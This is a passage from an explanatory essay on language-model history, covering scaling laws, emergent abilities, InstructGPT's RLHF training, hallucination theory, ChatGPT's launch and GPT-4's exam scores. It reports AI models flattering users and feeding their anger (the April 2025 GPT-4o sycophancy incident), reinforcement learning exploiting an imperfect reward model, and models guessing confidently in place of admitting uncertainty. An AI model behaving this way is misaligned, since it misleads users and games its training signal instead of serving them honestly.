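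The formula turned out to be faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have the original data, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered the results of 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The formula fit these results poorly. It also implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20 and its other two methods supported a figure close to that. The stated uncertainty was also suspiciously small, since DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify it.

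There were two causes. The paper had rounded its exponents, which made the text penalty about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as one of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

With this version, the predicted losses become 2.01 for GPT-3, 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's advantage over GPT-3 shrinks by about half, but the practical advice still holds, because Besiroglu and colleagues also found that about 20 tokens per parameter was best at Chinchilla's scale. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is a reason to train a smaller model for longer.

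Researchers are still revising these formulas. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla versions. On one set of training runs, its errors in predicting larger models were about a third as large as the Chinchilla formula's, but the two were about equally accurate for the most distant predictions.

### Lower loss and greater ability

Scaling laws predict loss rather than the abilities users care about. The formulas predict that Gopher and Chinchilla differ in loss by only 1 to 3%, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 school, university and professional subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and guessing gives 25%. Professional forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be about 63%, a level Chinchilla passed more than a year before that date.

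Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A lower average loss therefore made the model better at most things but didn't determine how much it improved at each. Kaplan and colleagues had expected something like this. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth overall even though the inventions behind it can't be inferred from it.

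### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but performance jumped at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

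One of their examples is WiC, a test of word meaning that GPT-3 failed. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed because it processed text in only one direction. Google's PaLM also processed text in one direction, but with 540 billion parameters it scored above chance, so increasing scale had been enough to improve the result.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose the answer to a sum has five tokens and the model gets credit only if all five are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. The table shows how p⁵ changes as p rises in equal steps.

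| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden, because a model that answers 0.2% of questions correctly will usually score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability.

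Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth curve. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. Finally, they produced a jump on purpose in a family of image-copying networks, whose improvement had looked smooth, by counting only copies whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

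Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell while the scores stayed flat. They thought strict scoring only partly explained the jumps, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because the model gets no credit until the right option becomes the most probable, and full credit after that.

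Better evidence for real jumps comes from tests with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at many points during training and recorded the probability they gave to the correct answer on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. This probability also stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in smooth measures, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during a single training run. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied are an example of a sharp change inside a network, because they form during a short stretch of training.

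So the original examples from GPT-3's arithmetic are weak evidence that anything sudden happened inside the models, though Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible. A jump in the strict score can still matter in practice, because someone who needs a correct sum has little use for an answer with only four of its five digits right. That person will notice a sudden change when the model starts to get whole answers right.

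### Predicting GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that OpenAI made using scaling laws before it had finished training GPT-4. The first was of the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted this loss by fitting the formula L = aC^b + c, which relates loss (L) to computation (C), to much smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation. The actual loss was very close to the forecast.

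The second forecast was about GPT-4's ability to write short Python functions. OpenAI used models with up to 1,000 times less computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the exercises in a set called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

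This was a success for scaling laws, because OpenAI recorded the forecasts in advance. It is weaker evidence on whether abilities appear suddenly, because to fit the HumanEval curve, OpenAI needed problems that each of its smaller models could solve at least once in many attempts. That requirement excludes the cases that concerned Wei and colleagues, where small models appear to fail completely.

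Some trends also changed direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds rather than by how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or total computation, citing competition and safety. Its charts show computation only relative to GPT-4's, which is set to 1. Outsiders can see that the forecast was accurate, but they can't apply the Chinchilla formula to GPT-4 as they can to GPT-3.

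### Have the returns run out?

Scaling laws themselves predict diminishing returns from more computation. If a developer increased Chinchilla's training computation tenfold three times, splitting each increase evenly between model size and training text, the corrected formula predicts that the loss would fall from 1.97 to 1.92, 1.89 and then 1.86. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by only about two-thirds as much as the one before, and under the formula the loss can never fall below 1.82. These figures go far beyond the data behind the formula, so they are only illustrative. The dispute is over whether such shrinking improvements in loss still produce worthwhile improvements in ability, and whether they could lead to AGI.

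The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that larger models alone could not produce AGI. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (February 2025) declared that pure scaling had failed to produce it. He argued that predicting words is different from the deep comprehension AGI would need, so better prediction need not bring comprehension. He also argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like Moore's Law, the trend in computer chips that held for decades and then arguably slowed.

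Marcus's main recent example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that reportedly used 15 times as much computation as Grok 2. It still made basic mistakes when he tried it, describing an earthquake in Montana that never happened and failing to label the parts of a bicycle. He also pointed to industry figures who had begun to talk about a limit to the gains from scaling, and to OpenAI's plans, which he read as an admission that larger clusters and more data would not be enough to produce GPT-5.

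The Grok example shows that 15 times more computation did not make a model reliable, but it isn't evidence that the scaling laws had failed. Those laws describe a model's loss rather than its reliability, and Marcus gave no figures for Grok's loss. Other items on his list, such as the cancellation of the Humane AI Pin, a wearable gadget, have little to do with scaling.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 eight days after his article. It was the company's largest model so far and answered without the long written reasoning of o1, so it came closer than most releases to testing the effect of scaling up pre-training alone. But OpenAI again withheld the model's size, the amount of training data and the computation used. A modest improvement would fit the scaling laws if computation had increased modestly, but would be disappointing if it had increased enormously, so we can't tell from GPT-4.5 whether gains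 had fallen below what the laws predicted. At most, the release could show whether users found the improvement worth the price.

By then developers had other ways to improve their models, including giving them more computation while they answered. Marcus accepted that this would help for a time, but doubted that it would work well outside mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Later models have done better outside those fields than he expected. Fried reported that GPT-6 Astra set new records in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, and could fill in a draft tax return and lay out a circuit board.

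Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run. Greg Brockman called it the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, in an interview quoted by PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Total computation also depends on how fast the chips run in practice and for how long. If each GPU averaged 10¹⁵ operations per second, a round figure chosen for illustration, one month of training would take 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations and four months about 10²⁷, roughly 800 and 3,300 times GPT-3's total. OpenAI has not published the actual total or how much of it went into pre-training.

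Size was not the only thing that changed. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research and investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. OpenAI's safety page for the model mentions changes to the mix of pre-training data and to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning. For the first time at OpenAI, other AI models also played a significant part in supervising the training.

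Sunehag (2026) explains in *From Grind to Grasp* why an improvement is hard to interpret when many things change at once. It may come from giving a system more computation for a task, from changing the trained model, or from letting it use the results of earlier work, and each would show something different. Gopher and Chinchilla make a useful comparison because DeepMind kept the computation and most of the design the same, whereas many things changed between Astra and its predecessors.

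Astra is therefore good evidence against the view that progress had stalled in early 2025. It is also compatible with Marcus's narrower claim that scaling alone would not be enough, since OpenAI did much more than scale. Testing that claim would require OpenAI to publish the loss that the full-sized model reached and a forecast of it from smaller models trained in the same way, as it did for GPT-4. OpenAI would also have to publish the model sizes and amounts of training data, which it left out in 2023.

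## How a text predictor became ChatGPT, and what its release changed

GPT-3 could do many tasks, but only if the user wrote a prompt that made the right answer a likely continuation. OpenAI illustrated this by asking it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with more requests of the same kind, starting with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, answered that astronauts travelled to the moon and sent home photographs for everyone to look at. Lecture slides from Linköping University (2024) reproduce both answers in full.

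GPT-3 was doing what OpenAI had trained it to do. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage. The request could easily have come from a worksheet, where the next line would probably be another exercise.

Making the model larger would not necessarily help. The scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and a better predictor might still treat a question as part of a worksheet and write more questions instead of answering it, only more convincingly.

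### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI closed this gap. The company hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, and chose them partly for their ability to recognise harmful text. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out early versions of InstructGPT through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. The training had three steps:

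1. Labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers that the models had written. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
3. The model from step 1 wrote answers to prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

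Steps 2 and 3 are the RLHF part. Ranking is an efficient way to collect judgements, because a labeller who puts nine answers in order has compared 36 pairs. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other answer and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that a labeller would prefer it is 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

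Any two labellers made the same choice only about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%.

Because the reward model is imperfect, an answer can get a high score without being good, and reinforcement learning tends to find such answers. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model produced in step 1:

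r(x, y) − β log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

The model in training gives the answer y probability p_new, the step 1 model gave it probability p_old, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely, the logarithm of p_new/p_old is 4.6, so the penalty is 4.6β. Changing the model's behaviour is worthwhile only where it improves the score by more than the penalty.

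Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". Strengthening the drift penalty did not fully fix the problem. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, which was next-token prediction on ordinary text, worked better, but the final models still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

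### What the labellers preferred

OpenAI trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of a common baseline, a 175-billion-parameter model that had completed only step 1. On this measure, the smallest InstructGPT model did better than the full GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

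When labellers compared answers from the 175-billion-parameter versions of InstructGPT and GPT-3, they preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, which is more help than most users would give GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Customers had written the original prompts for InstructGPT models, which could have biased the test towards InstructGPT. The results were also similar with labellers who had produced none of the training data, though OpenAI had recruited both groups through the same companies. The training labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed OpenAI's written instructions.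 The results show what these people preferred, and other users might choose differently.

The results also don't mean that the small model knew more than GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because there was too little of it to teach much. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3.

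A small amount of computation could still teach something important, so that figure alone isn't conclusive. Better evidence comes from tasks that were rare in the new training data. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT could write a story in French. It could also answer questions about computer code. GPT-3 could do these things too, but it needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT seems to have learned a general habit of following instructions and applied it to knowledge from pre-training.

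Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. One reason is that academic tests favour tasks that are easy to mark, such as classifying a text or answering a question about it. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Kahn (2022) concluded in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* that academic benchmarks might be a poor guide to what businesses want from a language model.

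Training a model to follow instructions can also make it follow harmful ones. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but when the prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It was also no less biased than GPT-3 on tests of social stereotypes.

### Answers that please

The reward model estimates how much people will like an answer. People usually like answers that are true and useful, but they may also like ones that flatter them or just sound careful. InstructGPT showed early signs of this problem. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this hedging by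 telling labellers to reward answers that didn't overstate certainty.

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered theories it attributed to some experts instead of rejecting the idea. Ouyang and colleagues thought this happened because too few training prompts contained false premises. OpenAI's priorities were also inconsistent. When helpfulness clashed with truthfulness or avoiding harm, labellers put helpfulness first during training but last in the final evaluation.

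A much more visible failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company did not isolate the effect of any single change.

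OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured roughly what the new training signal had rewarded, which was whether people liked the answers.

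The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat serious problems with a model's behaviour as a reason not to launch.

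That may catch the worst cases, but it leaves the incentive in place. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that fully solving it would require bigger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Why the models state falsehoods with confidence

Human feedback made the model less likely to make up information, but did not stop it from doing so. On tasks that require the model to use only information from the text it receives, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

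Plausible falsehoods of this kind are called hallucinations. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and two other chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong answers. Kalai and two of his three co-authors worked at OpenAI. The team traced hallucinations to two causes, one in pre-training and one in how developers test the finished models.

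Birthdays illustrate the first cause. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model can learn the date only if the training text contained it. But any model that has learned to write biographies has also learned that a date follows "was born on", so it will supply a date even when it hasn't learned the right one.

Kalai and colleagues made this precise by comparing two jobs, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Any language model can do the second job if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They proved that

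error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of statements the model generates that are false. The misclassification rate is how often it wrongly sorts statements into true and false when half are true and half are random falsehoods. V/E is the number of possible true statements divided by the number of possible false ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies in the training text, and pre-training tends to keep it small.

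Suppose a model has no information about a group of people's birthdays. It can tell true dates from false ones no better than chance, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.003. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 0.997 − δ, which is consistent with a random guess being wrong 364 times in 365.

The theory also gives a way to estimate how often such errors occur. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has only been pre-trained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the training text is true.

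Hallucination is not inevitable, though, because the theorem applies only to models that predict text well. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it is useless at predicting text. Later training could in principle teach models that predict well to say "I don't know" when they lack the answer.

The 2025 theory extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala but defines errors differently. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework had no separate notion of truth. A fact was anything that could appear in the kind of documents the model had learned from. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is a correct new discovery. In the 2025 theory, Kalai and colleagues define errors as falsehoods, which is closer to the ordinary meaning.

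The second cause is that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when uncertain will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They proposed that each question state how confident the model must be before answering. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by answering, so "I don't know" is the better response. A model that is 95% sure would average half a point and should answer.

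The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less. An InstructGPT experiment suggests that models can be more cautious when asked. Ouyang and colleagues told GPT-3 and InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" when they weren't certain. InstructGPT tended, more than GPT-3 did, to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods.

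Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Some mistakes have nothing to do with missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, while a reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and counted one. How often today's models hallucinate depends heavily on how obscure the questions are and whether the model can look things up, so no single figure can describe it.

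### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. According to a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, many employees didn't notice the launch, and some of those who did notice bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the team hadn't wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

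The table separates what OpenAI already had from what it added.

| Part of ChatGPT | Before November 2022 | At the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-3.5 series, fully trained by early 2022 | A model from that series |
| Human feedback | The method used for InstructGPT | Nearly the same method, with conversations as training data |
| Format | Mostly single requests and answers | A dialogue with follow-up questions |
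| Access | An API for customers, for a long time with a waiting list | A free website for the public |

RLHF was older still, and OpenAI described it as "an existing technique" when it introduced InstructGPT. Researchers had first developed it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and OpenAI had then used it to train models that summarise text.

Trainers taught ChatGPT to hold a conversation by writing sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. They could draw on a model's suggestions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Users rarely get a request right the first time, and ChatGPT let them ask for a shorter version or point out a mistake instead of rewriting the prompt, as they had to with InstructGPT. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to challenge false premises, which InstructGPT did poorly,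 and to refuse inappropriate requests.

Before ChatGPT, Google already had two chatbots, Meena and its successor LaMDA, but had not opened them to the general public. In an interview summarised in TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that Google's chatbots were more specialised for chatting than his own company's work. They often played a character, he said, and people used them more for fun than for practical work such as reorganising code. Schulman is not a neutral judge, but the contrast helps explain why ChatGPT seemed useful as well as entertaining.

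The first reactions from AI specialists were mixed. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* found that ChatGPT wrote more skillfully and coherently than its predecessors but still had the usual weaknesses of large language models. OpenAI warned at launch that some answers would sound plausible but be wrong or nonsensical.

### How many people use it, and for what

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The Fuqua School of Business paper *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports that by mid-2025, more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending over 18 billion messages. Those weekly users amounted to nearly a tenth of the world's adults.

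OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). The company had planned to reach a billion by the end of 2025 (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry heats up*, 2026). The latest count, from December 2026, is about 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, roughly one for every twelve users (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

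The number of subscribers grew by about 70% in nine months if businesses are counted in both February and December. It appears to have doubled because the 50 million that OpenAI reported in February 2026 covered only individuals, while the December figure includes businesses. OpenAI also had over 9 million paying business users in February, according to a report in Chinese, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

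The number of weekly users is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that someone with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once, as OpenAI's own research acknowledges. Even after a large correction, ChatGPT would still have hundreds of millions of weekly users.

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users faster than Facebook reached a billion users, which took six years according to BNN Bloomberg and eight and a half according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The two figures probably count from different starting dates, since Facebook opened to students in 2004 and to the general public in 2006. The comparison also needs some care because far more people had smartphones and internet access when ChatGPT launched.

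The most detailed evidence on what people do with ChatGPT comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and universities. They used an automated system to classify about 1.5 million conversations so that they would not have to read people's messages. Practical guidance, looking for information, and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming was a fairly small share.

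Use for work had grown steadily, but non-work use had grown faster and made up more than 70% of messages by mid-2025. Early users were mostly men, but the gender gap had narrowed sharply, and use was growing faster in poorer countries than in richer ones.

The sample covers only consumer plans, as OpenAI noted in its summary. It excludes company accounts and software that uses the models through the API, so it understates how much people use the models for work, and probably for programming too. It also predates most of the features that let ChatGPT carry out tasks as an agent.

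This range of uses is good evidence that ChatGPT is a general-purpose system, but much weaker evidence of AGI. Sycophancy weakens the case for AGI further, because flattery can also keep people using ChatGPT.

### How Google and investors responded

ChatGPT was a possible threat to Google's main business, search, because a chatbot can answer a question directly instead of returning a list of links. In January 2023, Fortune China (2023) reported that Google had over 90% of the worldwide search market and Microsoft's Bing had about 3%. Search had earned Google $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, around 60% of its revenue. Microsoft reportedly planned to build ChatGPT into Bing, which Fortune China called perhaps Microsoft's only real chance to challenge Google's dominance.

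Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and ran it on LaMDA, the technology it had held back. An advertisement for Bard contained a hallucination, crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value the day the error was reported.

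Microsoft, already an investor in OpenAI, announced a further investment of several billion dollars in January 2023. An analyst at Morningstar told Fortune China that the partnership was good publicity for Microsoft's cloud business even if it brought in no immediate revenue. Rivals to ChatGPT multiplied, and by November 2023 there were enough freely available models for a survey, *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), to examine whether they were catching up. ChatGPT's competitors now include Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

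Google's quick response suggests that OpenAI's lead in technique was fairly small. Google could announce a rival within ten weeks because it already had a conversational model. It had since changed its estimate of how many people wanted one and how much it stood to lose by waiting.

### Technique or release?

The history of InstructGPT offers some evidence that ChatGPT was a milestone of adoption more than of technique. From January 2021, OpenAI's customers could use an early version of InstructGPT that had learned only from labellers' example answers. A year later, OpenAI made versions trained with human feedback the default on its API. Models of that kind were on sale for at least ten months before ChatGPT without attracting a mass audience. In November 2022, OpenAI put a similar system on a free website, and a million people used it within days.

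ChatGPT also ran on a newer model and was trained in dialogue, so some of its appeal must have come from better answers. But OpenAI's staff knew how good the answers were, and none of those who placed bets expected more than 100,000 users. They underestimated how much it would matter that anyone could type a question and get a reply.

Free access wouldn't have been enough to make ChatGPT popular without the earlier technical work. In the same month that ChatGPT came out, Meta released a public demo of its language model Galactica and withdrew it after three days of criticism. A VentureBeat reporter who tried ChatGPT was pleased to find safeguards, recalling that Galactica had produced antisemitic text. Galactica was meant for scientific writing, so the two products are not closely comparable. Still, a free chatbot that often ignored requests or insulted people would probably not have kept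 hundreds of millions of users.

The claim is therefore right about November 2022, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the technique was unimportant. Pre-training supplied most of the ability, and InstructGPT made that ability easy to use. OpenAI then released ChatGPT to the public, and the response led companies and investors to spend far more on later models.

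## What GPT-4's test results show about general ability

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 and published its results on more than 30 exams and coding tests written for people. These results were more direct evidence of what OpenAI's models could do than ChatGPT's popularity was. The best-known result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which aspiring lawyers take in much of the United States.

### From a test score to an ability

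An exam covers only a small part of what it is meant to measure. The bar exam consists of 200 multiple-choice questions and a few essays, while a lawyer's work includes interviewing clients and noticing what they have left out. Examiners rely on the exam because people who have the knowledge and skill to pass it usually have, or can soon acquire, much of the rest. Psychologists call a test valid if its scores support the conclusions people draw from them.

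Inferring general ability from a test score can fail for a machine. Someone who can multiply eight-digit numbers mentally is probably good at mathematics in general, but a pocket calculator that does the same can only do arithmetic. To conclude that GPT-4 had the abilities of a person with the same score, we would have to assume that it hadn't learned the answers in advance, that the comparison with human test-takers was fair, and that tested and untested abilities go together in a model as they do in people.

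The last assumption drew the most criticism. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it could often answer with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. They added that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, where language models are strongest, and too little on practical skills.

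### GPT-4's results

The table shows some of the scores OpenAI reported. The figures in brackets are percentiles, so "90th" means the model did better than about 90% of the people who took the exam.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (10th) | 298 of 400 (90th) |
| LSAT, for entry to law school | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Verbal, for entry to graduate school | 154 of 170 (63rd) | 169 of 170 (99th) |
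| GRE Quantitative | 147 of 170 (25th) | 163 of 170 (80th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (54th) | 4 of 6 (54th) |
| AP Calculus BC, for advanced school students | 1 of 5 (0–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12, the same for older students | 30 of 150 (4th–8th) | 60 of 150 (45th–66th) |
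| Codeforces, programming contests | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 improved on most of the exams without being trained specifically for any of them. It also did well on tests designed for language models. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best earlier system. When OpenAI translated MMLU into 26 other languages, GPT-4 did better in 24 of them than any earlier model had in English.

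Most of this ability came from pre-training. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before training on human feedback and 74.0% after. This fits OpenAI's earlier suggestion that this training mainly brings out abilities a model already has.

But GPT-4's pattern of scores was unlike a person's. On the AMC 10, it got 5 of 25 questions right, about what someone would get by guessing among the five options. On the harder AMC 12, it got 10 right. Luck may explain part of that gap, since each contest has only 25 questions, but a student with an average score on the harder contest would rarely score as low as chance on the easier one. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 could make simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its competence in so many fields.

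### The bar exam percentile

The bar exam result was surprising because half of the marks are for essays, and GPT-4 had not improved on GPT-3.5 in any of the three other exams that rely heavily on writing. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, investigated the origin of the 90th-percentile figure, for which OpenAI's report cited no source. The figure probably came from a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam. The footnote referred to a percentile chart from a recent sitting.

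The only published chart that fits comes from a February bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than first-time takers. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
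| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
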